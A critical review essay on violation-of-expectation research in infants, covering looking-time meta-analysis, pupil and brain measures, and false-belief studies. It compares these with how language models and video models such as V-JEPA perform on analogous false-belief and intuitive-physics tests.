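The evidence on publication bias is mixed. Egger's test, which checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, suggested that some small or negative violation effects were missing from the sample. Selection models, which test for a surplus of significant results, detected no such problem. Two corrections for bias reduced the violation effect to 0.166 and 0.228, both reliably above zero. Neither test showed bias in the novelty effect, which is unsurprising because the original researchers had not set out to study it.

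### What the different predictors establish

Kunin and colleagues found that habituation predicted the size of the novelty effect, whereas age predicted the size of the violation effect. They reasoned that if the violation effect were just a novelty effect, as some critics say, anything that enlarges one should enlarge the other. They concluded that the two kinds of looking come from processes that are "distinct—or at least not identical".

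Looking time for the expected event is used in both subtractions, with opposite signs. If an infant watches that event for 3 extra seconds, her novelty effect rises by 3 and her violation effect falls by 3. A predictor that influenced only that trial would therefore seem to distinguish the two effects. Kunin and colleagues estimated both effects in a single model to deal with this overlap. The overlap cannot fully explain the age result, because a change in looking at the expected event alone would have changed both effects by equal amounts, and they changed by 1.32 and 0.45 seconds.

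The habituation result is more vulnerable to chance variation in looking times, because the experimenter starts the test once the infant's looks have become short, and some of those looks are short by chance. Suppose an infant's looks vary randomly around 10 seconds, and habituation ends on a 6-second look. Her next look is still expected to last 10 seconds even if nothing on the stage has changed, which would produce a 4-second "novelty effect" without any novelty. Familiarization ends after a set number of trials, so it doesn't select for short looks. At least part of the difference between the two kinds of study could therefore be an artefact of when the experimenter ended habituation.

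Kunin and colleagues regard their results on individual infants as their strongest evidence, but part of it has the same problem. Among infants in familiarization studies, those who would have met a standard habituation criterion showed a much larger novelty effect than those who would not, and almost exactly the same violation effect. But the criterion requires short looks on the last three trials, and the novelty effect is calculated by subtracting the look on the final trial. Infants who meet the criterion will therefore tend to have a large novelty effect because less is subtracted. This objection applies less to a separate result from the habituation studies. Infants who needed fewer trials to habituate showed a larger novelty effect but no larger violation effect, and the number of trials isn't used to calculate either effect.

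The novelty effect also includes influences other than the expected event's new appearance. Half of the infants saw the unexpected event first, so their interest or fatigue could have carried over to the expected event. An infant might also watch the expected event for longer because she is working out why the character has changed its path. That would be a conceptual response, even though the event breaks no expectation.

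Age is the other predictor, but a larger violation effect in younger infants is not clear evidence that they understand concepts. Hunter and Ames expect a familiarity preference to last longer in younger infants, which would also make the effect larger at younger ages wherever the unexpected event repeats a motion from habituation. Two other results in the meta-analysis count against this explanation. The effect was about the same size whether the two test events were equally new or the unexpected one was more familiar, and it changed little when infants were habituated, which should weaken a familiarity preference. Kunin and colleagues add that the effect may not really shrink with age, because researchers may design easier experiments for younger infants.

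The way the studies were chosen gives a better argument against novelty as the explanation. A study was included only if its unexpected event was no more visually novel, relative to the earlier trials, than its expected event. If infants only preferred novelty, they would look equally at both events or longer at the expected one, but they looked about 2 seconds longer at the unexpected one. This argument doesn't need the predictors, but it depends on the coders' judgments of visual novelty being correct.

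The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that the violation effect is more than a novelty effect. It doesn't show that the effect is conceptual, because the unexpected events may still have been more salient than the expected ones. Control conditions can test for this, but Kunin and colleagues left 31 control studies out of their main analyses.

### Pupils and looks at a parent

A measure sensitive to violations but not to novelty would avoid much of this difficulty. Jackson and Sirois (2009), in *Infant cognition*, proposed measuring pupil dilation in a design that crosses an event's familiarity with its possibility. They presented their experiment as an illustration and argued that pupil size can help interpret looking times that fit more than one explanation. Pupils also widen in dimmer light and with general arousal, so researchers still need the crossed design to tell what caused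 a pupil response.

Infants' looks at a parent might also help separate violated expectation from visual novelty. In 2007, Walden and colleagues repeated Wynn's arithmetic task and found that infants turned to their parent more often after a wrong number of puppets than after a right one. But the wrong number was also the familiar number, as in Wynn's study. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, designed a task to separate responses to a violation from responses to a new object.

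Twenty 6-month-olds watched films of a hand placing a toy behind a screen, which then came down to reveal the toy, until they habituated. Half saw a hedgehog and half a snail. For ten infants, the hand then brought in the new toy, and the screen came down to reveal it. For the remaining ten, the hand hid the familiar toy, but the screen came down to reveal the new one. Both groups looked longer at the stage than on the last habituation trial, with no significant difference between the groups. Only the infants who saw the impossible switch looked at their parent more often, averaging 1.88 looks on the first test trial compared with 0.38 on the last habituation trial. The other group averaged 1.1 looks on the first test trial.

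Dunn and Bremner conclude that infants look at a parent specifically in response to violations, because both groups saw an equally new toy. However, one group had already seen the new toy in the hand before the screen came down, which is when the count of looks began. The group that saw the impossible switch first saw the new toy at that moment, so the groups differed in how recently they had first seen it as well as in whether anything impossible had happened. Hiding the toy inside a closed hand would help, because infants would then first see the new toy when the screen came down, without having seen a different one go in.

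The sample is also small. With ten infants in each group, the lack of a significant difference in looking time is poor evidence that no difference existed. The reported averages of 1.88 and 0.38 are odd, since whole-number counts could produce them with eight infants but not with ten.

### Brain responses in adults

In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They scanned 17 adults in one experiment and 32 in another as they watched animations based on infant studies. In the physical violations, for example, solid objects passed through each other. In the psychological ones, agents changed goals or took needlessly long routes.

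In most cases, Liu and colleagues used separate tasks to locate the relevant regions in each person's brain. To find regions that track physical or social events, for example, they showed participants moving dots that behaved like either colliding objects or interacting people. They then compared each region's response to expected and unexpected animations.

| Region | Process it stands for | Stronger response to unexpected events |
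|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex and a motion area | Early visual processing | None found |
| Left supramarginal gyrus | Physical prediction | Physical events only |
| Superior temporal sulcus | Psychological prediction | No consistent effect |
| Right frontal and anterior parietal cortex | Goal-directed attention | Both physical and psychological events |

The early visual regions responded to visually new events, so insensitivity alone doesn't explain why they responded similarly to expected and unexpected ones. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that unexpected events attract attention only through low-level novelty. But their second experiment matched the expected and unexpected animations on low-level visual features, and successful matching would produce roughly the same result. We can therefore infer little from it about older infant studies with less careful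 matching.

The attention regions responded to both kinds of violation, as they would if they detected only that something was unusual. The left supramarginal gyrus was more selective, responding mainly to physical violations. Liu and colleagues noticed this response in an exploratory analysis of the first experiment, preregistered it as a prediction and found it again in the second, where the estimates were 0.51 for physical violations (p = 0.023) and −0.24 for psychological ones (not significant).

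The paper gives the same statistics for this interaction and for the region's overall preference for physical events, which looks like a copying error. The two separate estimates imply a somewhat smaller interaction than the printed one.

Even a selective response doesn't show that the region detected the violation. A surprised viewer may think harder about how the objects moved, which would raise activity in a region for physical reasoning after another region had detected the violation. Liu and colleagues leave open which region signals the violation first.

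The participants were also adults, who know that objects are solid. Their scans show how the brain responds to these events in someone who has the concept, but not whether an infant's brain responds the same way.

### The dispute over the method

Paulus (2022) argues in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* that it no longer should. He ranks looking-time methods by how much researchers must assume to use them. To report a preference when an infant looks longer at one of two pictures, a researcher has to assume little more than a link between looking and attention. Habituation adds assumptions about memory. The violation-of-expectation method further assumes that infants interpret a staged scene as the researcher intended and that they look longer because it surprised them. Stahl and Kibbe replied later that year in *Great expectations*, and Margoni and colleagues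 have since published a longer defence of the method.

Paulus's central objection is that inferring knowledge from looking involves two weak steps. The first is from looking to surprise, because people also stare out of fear, desire or disgust. In ordinary life we can ask them why or see what else is going on. The second is from surprise to knowledge, because even real surprise does not reveal what the person knew.

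Stahl and Kibbe respond that other measures agree with looking time. They cite Berger and colleagues, who found brain activity associated with error detection when infants saw the wrong answers in Wynn's task. This finding supports inferring surprise from looking time, but it can't remove the familiarity confound in the events.

Experiments are more persuasive when they also test infants who have been given an explanation for the apparent violation. In one that Margoni and colleagues describe, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window in its upper half but never appeared in the window. Infants of five and a half months looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. Other infants were first shown two tall rabbits standing on either side of the screen, and two short ones in the same positions. They looked equally long at both events, presumably because a second tall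 rabbit could explain why none appeared in the window. Both groups saw the same test events, and the second group had seen both tall and short pairs beforehand, so neither the look of the events nor simple familiarity easily accounts for the difference.

Paulus also argues that simple perceptual processes can explain many findings. Schöner and Thelen's model, which used only activation and inhibition and had no concept of an object, reproduced the rotating-screen results, including some puzzling effects of the order of events. Stahl and Kibbe object that critics give each experiment its own perceptual explanation and ignore the consistent pattern across many experiments. That consistency is evidence, but experiments with the same design can share a confound, and selective publication can make a pattern look more consistent than it is.

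Stahl and Kibbe also point to controls within individual studies. Kibbe and Leslie found that 6-month-olds looked longer when a hidden doll's face turned into a ball, or a ball into a face, but not when the face was upside down. Turning the face over keeps its colours and shapes, so those alone cannot explain the result. But infants may be perceptually sensitive to upright faces, so the control does not establish that they were thinking about what kind of thing the object was.

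A simple preference for symmetrical or lopsided scenes cannot explain all three results of a study of 19-month-olds by Bian and colleagues, in which a monkey puppet shared out two items. When both recipients were giraffes, infants expected an equal split and looked longer at an unequal one. When one recipient was a monkey and the other a giraffe, infants looked longer at an equal split than at one that gave the monkey both items. But when the puppet brought three items and kept one, infants again looked longer at unequal splits. The study is still worth repeating, since Stahl and Kibbe acknowledge that replications of work on infants' social expectations have had mixed results.

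Margoni and colleagues list many reasons why infants might miss a violation they are able to detect, including both too few and too many trials before the test. There are so many ways to explain away a failed experiment that Paulus doubts any failure could count against the method.

But some of these excuses have led to new tests. Infants of six and a half months failed to notice that a ball had apparently fitted into a container half its width. Aguiar and Baillargeon suspected that the earlier trials, in which the ball always fitted, had made the infants stop checking. When they removed the container from those trials, infants detected the violation. An explanation that predicts a new result deserves more credit than one offered only after a failed replication.

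Infants sometimes look longer at the *expected* event, which Margoni and colleagues attribute to influences such as wariness or distress. They know of only a few such cases, and Kunin and colleagues found no sign in their meta-analysis that studies split into two groups with opposite effects. But the meta-analysis left out several papers that reported familiarity effects, because they lacked the necessary data, so longer looking at the expected event may be more common than the sample suggests.

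The defenders are weakest on the objection that these abilities don't show up in other behavior. Researchers credit infants with understanding social dominance, though infants form no hierarchies of their own. Children several years older sometimes fail when they have to search for an object or answer a question using knowledge credited to infants. Stahl and Kibbe note that infants also reach for hidden objects and imitate other people's goals, and that a harder task can hide what a child knows. That may be true, but Paulus asks how anyone could prove it if researchers can dismiss every contrary measure as too demanding. Stahl and Kibbe do not say what pattern of failures would change their minds.

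Individual differences help separate violated expectation from novelty. According to Margoni and colleagues, the infants who responded most strongly at 11 months when an object passed through an obstacle also did so at 17 months when an object stayed up without support. The response at 17 months predicted how bothered parents said their children were at age 3 by not understanding something, but not how attracted they said the children were to new things. This is evidence that the response to violations reflects something more lasting than a taste for novelty, though it does not identify the knowledge behind it.

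Stahl and Kibbe's appeal to learning theory has the same limitation. They argue that leading theories all treat prediction errors as the basis of learning. But one theory they cite, the Rescorla-Wagner model, describes learning by association, and a creature that learned only by association would also make prediction errors.

Paulus is right that a difference in looking time alone cannot establish the knowledge researchers often infer from it, and Margoni and colleagues largely agree. He goes too far in concluding that infant psychology should abandon the method. He suggests eye tracking as a more precise tool, but it records where infants look, and researchers must still infer why. The rabbit experiment shows that a good control can rule out particular rival explanations in looking-time studies.

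### Testing familiarity preference directly

Much of this dispute depends on knowing when infants prefer the familiar, but Paulus notes that the evidence for Hunter and Ames's account is less clear than one would wish. *ManyBabies 5*, a large collaborative study, will test whether infants' preferences depend on their age, how much exposure they have had and how complex the display is. The available manuscript was written before data collection. Lancaster University's *ManyBabies 5* page lists the project as active until 31 August 2026, and no results appear to be public as of early October.

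## False belief: infants' looking times and language models' word probabilities

Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. A child is then asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes home. The correct answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi thinks the chocolate is still there. A child who answers "green" has said where the chocolate is and ignored what Maxi believes.

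Wimmer and Perner told this story to children in the early 1980s. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9 (reported in Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, 2026). Researchers have since adapted the false-belief task to measure infants' looking times and language models' word probabilities.

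### The green box and the yellow box

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, tested 56 infants who were on average 15 months and 7 days old. The infants watched an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box that stood next to a yellow one, and then reach into the green box on two more trials. Each infant then saw one of four events, in which the toy or a box moved by itself while the actor either watched or was behind closed doors. Finally, the actor reached into one box and paused.

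| Event before the test | Toy is in | Actor believes it is in | Infants looked longer when she reached into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow box shifts and returns, actor watching | green | green | yellow |
| Toy moves to yellow, actor watching | yellow | yellow | green |
| Toy moves to yellow, actor absent | yellow | green | yellow |
| Toy moves to yellow with actor watching, then back to green in her absence | green | yellow | green |

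In all four conditions, infants looked longer when the actor reached into the box that didn't match her belief. The effect was significant when her belief was true (p < 0.0008) and when it was false (p < 0.0004), although each condition compared two groups of only seven infants. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that 15-month-olds understand, at least implicitly, that people act on beliefs that may be wrong.

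The design crosses what the actor believes with whether it is true, which rules out several simple strategies. Infants who expected her to reach for the toy's real location would have shown the opposite pattern in both false-belief conditions. Infants who expected her to keep using the green box would have shown the opposite pattern in both conditions where she believed the toy was in the yellow one. But the actor always believes the toy is in the box where she last saw it, so the experiment can't distinguish infants who track her belief from infants who track only where she last saw the toy.

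### Novelty and forgetting

In *False belief in infancy*, Heyes argues that infants respond to new combinations of colours, shapes and movements. They had seen an arm move towards the green box three times and never towards the yellow one, so a reach to yellow was more novel. That reach was less novel when the toy had moved to yellow, because infants had already seen a similar movement.

This predicts the wrong result when the toy moves to yellow in the actor's absence, unless something cancels the effect of that movement. Heyes proposes that the actor's unexpected return made infants forget the toy's move through retroactive interference, in which a later event disrupts memory of an earlier one. However, the actor had also opened the doors and appeared in each of the three opening trials, so it is unclear why doing this again would be so disruptive. One movement of a toy towards yellow must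 also outweigh three reaches towards green. Scott and Baillargeon write in *How fresh a look?* that Heyes assumes memory of the opening trials fades quickly, and that they know of no evidence for this.

Scott and Baillargeon tested her account against their own earlier experiment with 18-month-olds. Two toy penguins looked identical when whole, but one could be separated into two pieces, and an actor repeatedly hid a key inside it. While the actor was away, an experimenter assembled the two-piece penguin and put it under a transparent cover, then put the solid penguin under an opaque one. When she returned, she should have mistaken the visible penguin for the solid one and looked for the two-piece penguin under the opaque cover. Infants looked longer when she reached for the transparent cover.

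Heyes proposed that the actor's return made infants forget which penguin was visible, so reaching for a whole penguin seemed new. This should also happen when the actor has no key to hide, but in a version without the key, infants looked about equally at the two reaches. That is good evidence against Heyes's explanation of the penguin experiment, although a key might also help infants keep track of the penguin it goes into. It is less direct evidence about the boxes, where the movements were different. Heyes recommended repeating false-belief experiments with inanimate objects in place of the agent, which would test the novelty account more directly.

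*Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* tested whether forgetting was related to infants' performance in a false-belief task. Infants' susceptibility to memory interference in a separate task was not associated with whether they looked ahead to the correct place in the false-belief task. But only 7 of the 22 infants looked there, so the study could reveal little about what causes success.

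### Interest contagion and altered memory

In 2010, Kovács and colleagues showed 7-month-olds films of a Smurf watching a ball roll behind a screen. At first, the screen fell to reveal the ball. Later, the ball rolled away and the screen fell to reveal an empty space. Infants looked longer at the empty space if the Smurf had left before the ball did, and so would still have believed the ball was there. Hirshkowitz and Rutherford (2021), in *Longer looking to agent with false belief*, used the same films and found a consistent result at 7 months but no such effect at 6 months.

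*Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* (Falck, Brinck and Lindgren, 2014) proposes that infants take more interest in events that someone else is watching, and remember them better. Infants who saw the Smurf watch the ball leave would then remember its departure more clearly and find the empty space less surprising. If so, the Smurf's presence when the screen falls should not affect looking times, and Kovács and colleagues found that it did not. The infants' extra looking is therefore unlikely to come from predicting what the Smurf will do next.

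Falck and colleagues accept that interest contagion alone can't explain Onishi and Baillargeon's results. They suggest varying the agent's visible interest separately from what she sees, but they report no such experiment.

A stronger version of the memory explanation would fit all four of Onishi and Baillargeon's conditions. If infants misremember the toy as being wherever the actor last saw it, and expect people to reach for things where they are, they would look longer at the same reaches as infants who attribute beliefs to the actor.

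*Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* reports this kind of mistake in younger infants. After an object moved without the agent seeing, 9-month-olds' pupils widened more when it reappeared in its true location than in the wrong one. The pattern reversed at 18 months, but the difference lasted less than a second and disappeared in the average over five seconds. Onishi and Baillargeon's infants were between these ages, so it is unclear which pattern they would have shown.

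### Behaviour rules and a change of actor

Perner and Ruffman suggested in 2005 that infants use a simple rule: people look for objects where they last saw them. This rule makes the same predictions as a belief account in all four conditions with the boxes. Onishi and Baillargeon acknowledged this but preferred their own explanation, partly because infants in their later work seemed to predict where an actor would search even when the actor had to infer the toy's location.

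Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, tested a case where the rule and the belief account make different predictions. One agent put a ball in a box and left, and a second agent moved it to a cup. When the first agent returned, the second told her, "The ball is in the cup!" Infants looked longer if she reached for the box, even though she had last seen the ball there. They did not show this pattern when the second agent said only "The ball and the cup!", so hearing the two nouns together does not explain the result. A defender of behaviour rules could add that people also search where they have been told an object is, but a rule that covers seeing, inferring and being told begins to resemble an understanding of belief.

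Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, replaced the original actor with a new one who knew nothing about the earlier events. The 16-month-olds still expected the newcomer to act on the original actor's belief, whether it was true or false. Neither an understanding of belief nor a rule about where a person last saw something should lead infants to expect this. An altered memory of where the toy is would explain it, because infants would then expect anyone to reach for the remembered location. By contrast, Scott and Baillargeon cite studies in which infants did not attribute one person's *preference* for an object to another person.

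Scott and Baillargeon counted more than 25 reports, using several methods, of false-belief understanding before age four, but many of these experiments use the same basic plot and so share its confounds. Several attempts to replicate the anticipatory-looking versions, which record where infants look before the agent acts, have also failed. ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between many laboratories, set out to test this method by comparing an agent who knows where something is with one who does not. Even a clear difference would not show whether infants understand false beliefs, because an agent can be ignorant of a location without having a false belief about it.

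On this evidence, infants around 15 months old are probably sensitive to what someone has witnessed, but it is much less certain that they understand it as *that person's* belief.

### From a reach to an unfinished sentence

The language-model test replaces the actor's reach with an unfinished sentence. In the false-belief version, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home, and the story ends with "David goes to get the wine from the". In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out. He leaves the house in both versions, so the mention of his absence can't explain a difference in the model's word probabilities.

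Researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the two locations:

log-odds = log₂ [p(garage) ÷ p(fridge)]

This equals the surprisal of "fridge" minus the surprisal of "garage". A positive value means the model assigns a higher probability to the garage, where the wine started. The probabilities below are invented.

| | p(garage) | p(fridge) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief story | 0.10 | 0.20 | −1 |
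| True-belief story | 0.05 | 0.40 | −3 |

The log-odds of "garage" over "fridge" are 2 bits higher in the false-belief story, so the model is sensitive to what David saw. But its answer to that story is wrong, because it still gives "fridge" the higher probability when David should look in the garage. Suppose the model has a bias that makes "fridge" four times as likely relative to "garage" in any story. Without it, the log-odds would be 2 bits higher in both stories, at +1 in the false-belief story and −1 in the other. Both answers would then be correct, but the difference would still be 2 bits. Comparing log-odds between stories therefore removes a constant bias towards one word, which an accuracy score does not.

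A language model might also assign a higher probability to a location because it is mentioned first or last. The 2022 study *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* controls for this by counterbalancing the 192 stories written for its experiment on GPT-3. Each of 12 scenarios has 16 versions, which cross the character's knowledge with the wording of the last sentence, the location mentioned first and the location mentioned last. Each location appears twice in every story. A model that always chose the last-mentioned location would score 50%, as would one that always chose the object's real location.

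Counterbalancing cannot remove the words describing what David saw. A model might have learned from similar stories that "while David is gone" is usually followed by a search in the old place. Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked that the 192 stories do not appear in the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two model families whose data is public. The models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, but they may still have learned the plot from similar stories.

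### How open models perform

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the stories to 41 models with public parameters. Fourteen were reliably more likely to choose the starting location after a false-belief story than after a true-belief one. The average score was 56.4%, and the best was 74.5%, about the same as GPT-3 in the original study. People scored about 82.7%. Larger models generally did better, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, but the best models had 13 billion parameters, while the largest in the main sample had at least 32 billion.

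Trott and colleagues then tested whether a model's log-odds could account for people's answers. In every case, what the character had seen still helped to predict those answers after the researchers controlled for the log-odds. Language statistics, at least as these models capture them, therefore do not fully explain people's answers.

They excluded closed models, partly because the companies behind them disclose too little about training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues included newer open models, such as OLMo 3, among the 17 they tested. Neither study shows how the strongest systems of 2026 would do on these stories.

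### What the word "thinks" does

Half of the 192 stories end with a sentence such as "David thinks the wine is in the" instead of "David goes to get the wine from the". The verb is a confound because people often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or wrong. "David thinks it's in the garage" can suggest that the wine isn't there. A model could choose the garage because of the verb, without tracking what David saw.

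Kouwenhoven and colleagues report OLMo 2's accuracy at the end of its main training on text, for each combination of story and wording. Converting these figures into counts gives the number of times out of 48 that each model favoured the starting location, which is correct only for the false-belief stories.

| Model size (parameters) | Last sentence | False belief | True belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
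| 7 billion | "goes to get" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| 13 billion | "goes to get" | 26 | 5 | 21 |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 45 | 39 | 6 |
| 32 billion | "goes to get" | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 47 | 31 | 16 |

When the stories ended in "thinks", the 13-billion model got 45 of the 48 false-belief stories right, but it also chose the starting location in 39 of the 48 stories where the character had watched the object move. Using only the false-belief stories would have made it look almost perfect. Without "thinks", it got only 26 false-belief stories right, but what the character had seen affected its answers more than three times as much. The smallest model in the table almost always chose the real location when the sentence said "goes to get", which could hide a smaller shift in its log-odds.

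Further training to follow instructions reduced this imbalance somewhat across the 17 models, while training for reasoning made it worse. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also calculated the average difference between a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's activations for the two wordings, and added it to the model's activations while it processed a "goes to get" story. The model then did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones, as if the sentence had said "thinks". But the two sentences differ in more than that verb, so the added difference may not represent "thinks" alone.

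People show the same bias. In Trott and colleagues' analysis, the effect of "thinks" on human answers was close to the middle of the range of its effects across models. People have the concept of belief and still show this bias, so the bias isn't evidence that a model lacks the concept. But it does make a model's success on false-belief stories that use "thinks" poor evidence that the model has the concept.

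### Asking about someone else

Ullman (2023) and Shapira and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to stories made models fail questions they had previously answered correctly. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) kept each story the same but asked about Marta, who moved the wine and always knows where it is.

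A model that keeps track of each character's knowledge should choose the fridge every time. OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, one of the best performers on the original task, tended to choose the garage when the sentence began "Marta thinks". Its answers about Marta also shifted towards the garage when David had a false belief, although Marta had just put the wine in the fridge. The bias from "thinks" can't explain the effect of David's belief, which suggests that the model partly attaches the mistaken belief to the story instead of to David. Rivière and colleagues did not test people on this version, so it is unclear how often they would make the same mistake.

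They also asked the model factual questions about the stories. It could usually report where the object was at the start and end, and who had moved it. But when asked who had put it in its first location, it favoured the answer "Marta" over "David", even when the questions about the two locations had the same wording. Rivière and colleagues argue that this makes its representation of the story incoherent. This failure matters less than the one about Marta's belief, because David could know where the wine was without having put it there.

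### Where the comparison with infants breaks down

Burnside's experiment and the Marta questions both change the person while keeping the earlier events the same. In both, one character's false belief affected what the infants expected, or the model predicted, about someone else. The model's error is more revealing because Marta knows the right answer, whereas Burnside's new actor knew nothing.

Infants and models may fail for different reasons despite the similarity. Infants may misremember where the toy is, but OLMo 2 can usually report the object's final location correctly. Some confounds apply to only one of the two, such as novel arm movements in a silent puppet show or the word "thinks" in a written story. Models are also trained on far more language than any person hears in a lifetime, probably including many descriptions of false-belief tasks, so their success cannot show how a 15-month-old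 with little language might succeed.

For models, researchers could easily write another altered version of the 192 stories, with a newcomer who has seen nothing. If a model assigns a high probability to David going to the garage and Marta going to the fridge, but doesn't strongly favor any location for the newcomer, a learned plot would be a much less plausible explanation for its predictions.

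## Prediction error in video models as a test of intuitive physics

Video models allow a closer comparison with infants than language models do, because researchers can show them nearly the same events they show infants, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The model predicts how the clip will continue, and researchers use its prediction error in place of looking time.

Piloto and colleagues did this in 2018, and in the same year Riochet and colleagues released IntPhys, a benchmark of computer-generated videos showing possible and impossible events. IntPhys and its successor, IntPhys 2, both group their videos in fours, so that each outcome is possible in one scene and impossible in another (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). For example, a ball rolling down a path can continue straight only if the path is clear, and can bounce back only if a brick obstacle blocks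 it. If one outcome always produced a larger error, regardless of the obstacle, the model would get one pair right and the other wrong, and score 50%. The Event Set × Event Set design protects infant studies in a similar way.

Piloto's group followed in 2022 with PLATO, a model that represents a scene as a set of separate objects. They released it with a set of test videos called Physical Concepts, which *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) later used to test other models. PLATO relies on masks that outline each object, so its designers had already built in the division of the world into objects.

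### How V-JEPA produces a surprise score

V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, gets no such help. It predicts *features*, the numbers a neural network uses to summarise each small patch of video. Predicting pixels instead would require predicting the exact colour of every leaf on a windy day. The model learns these features while it learns to predict them, so training favours features that keep what is predictable and discard the rest.

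During training, V-JEPA hides large blocks of a video. An encoder turns the visible part into features, and a predictor uses these to estimate the features of the hidden blocks. A second encoder, which is a slowly updated copy of the first, computes the target features. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, turned this into a test of physics without any further training:

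1. Take a window of 16 frames, which is about two seconds of an IntPhys video, and give the encoder only the first few.
2. Have the predictor estimate the features of the remaining frames.
3. Use the second encoder to compute the actual features of those frames from the whole window.
4. Measure the distance between the predicted and actual features.
5. Move the window forward by two frames and repeat until the end of the video.

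The surprise at time t is

Sₜ = ‖ p(f(first C frames)) − g(all C + M frames) ‖₁

where f is the encoder, p is the predictor, and g is the second encoder, of whose output only the features for the last M frames count. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean adding up the absolute differences. If the predictor gave three features as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and they turned out to be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the surprise would be 0.1 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.4.

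The surprise of a whole video is either the average or the maximum of these values. Researchers count a pair as correct if the impossible video has a higher surprise than the possible one.

This score is a distance between features, whereas the surprisal of a word is derived from its probability. Nobody chose the features, so it is hard to predict which visible changes will make the score large.

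### Nearly perfect scores on IntPhys

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on two sets of computer-generated videos, IntPhys and GRASP, and on filmed events from the InfLevel-lab benchmark. V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two large multimodal language models of the time did little better than untrained networks.

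"Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos" concludes that a model can come to understand intuitive physics just by learning to predict features. It argues that such a model doesn't need built-in core knowledge, the innate systems for representing objects that some psychologists credit to infants. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on each property in IntPhys.

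Garrido and colleagues used 20 untrained networks with random weights as their main control. These networks have learned nothing about objects, but they still produce an error for every video. If the impossible videos happened to have more motion or sharper edges, the untrained networks might score above 50% too. The team compared them with five trained models, using a smaller version of V-JEPA than the one that produced the headline figures.

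| Property | Benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Shape constancy | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

Training V-JEPA made no significant difference to its results for solidity, collision or colour constancy on GRASP, or for solidity and gravity on InfLevel-lab. The InfLevel-lab result is weak evidence about whether V-JEPA understands physics, because those videos make sense only to a viewer who remembers an earlier clip showing, for example, whether a container has a bottom, and V-JEPA's window is too short to cover both.

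Untrained networks scored 58% on support, which suggests that GRASP's pairs differ in some irrelevant way, though not by enough to explain a score of 98%. But this control can only reveal confounds that affect a network with random weights. A trained model might have learned that falling things usually keep falling, without learning that what is underneath them matters.

Garrido and colleagues found another confound when they tried to fix the InfLevel-lab tests. They relabelled the videos as if every container were an ordinary one, so that the correct answer no longer depended on an earlier clip. V-JEPA's accuracy rose, but so did that of the untrained networks. In the gravity videos, the impossible version shows an object dropping through a cup and bouncing on the table, while nothing more happens in the possible version. A bouncing object is harder to predict whether or not the event is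 possible. Garrido and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the improvement.

A violation also has only a small effect on the score. For object permanence on IntPhys, possible videos had an average surprise of about 0.56, and their impossible partners scored 0.008 higher, or about 1.4%. The standard deviation among possible videos was 0.016, about twice that increase. A matched pair removes this variation because its two videos differ only in the violation.

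The task is much harder when the possible and impossible videos aren't matched. On the private IntPhys test set, the largest V-JEPA made errors on only 0.3% of matched object-permanence pairs. When the two videos came from different scenes, the possible one had the higher average surprise 38% of the time. Using each video's maximum surprise instead reduced this error rate to 19%, which was better than people's 24%.

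### Near chance in more realistic scenes

A Meta team with some of the same members released IntPhys 2 in 2025. It has 1,416 photorealistic videos, many with a moving camera, and objects can stay hidden for longer than in the original IntPhys. The table gives the accuracies that Bordes and colleagues report.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
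| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| People | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The comparison between people and models favours the models. People rated videos one at a time, whereas the researchers compared each model's errors within matched pairs. For the main set, the researchers also reported model results from the best of several settings.

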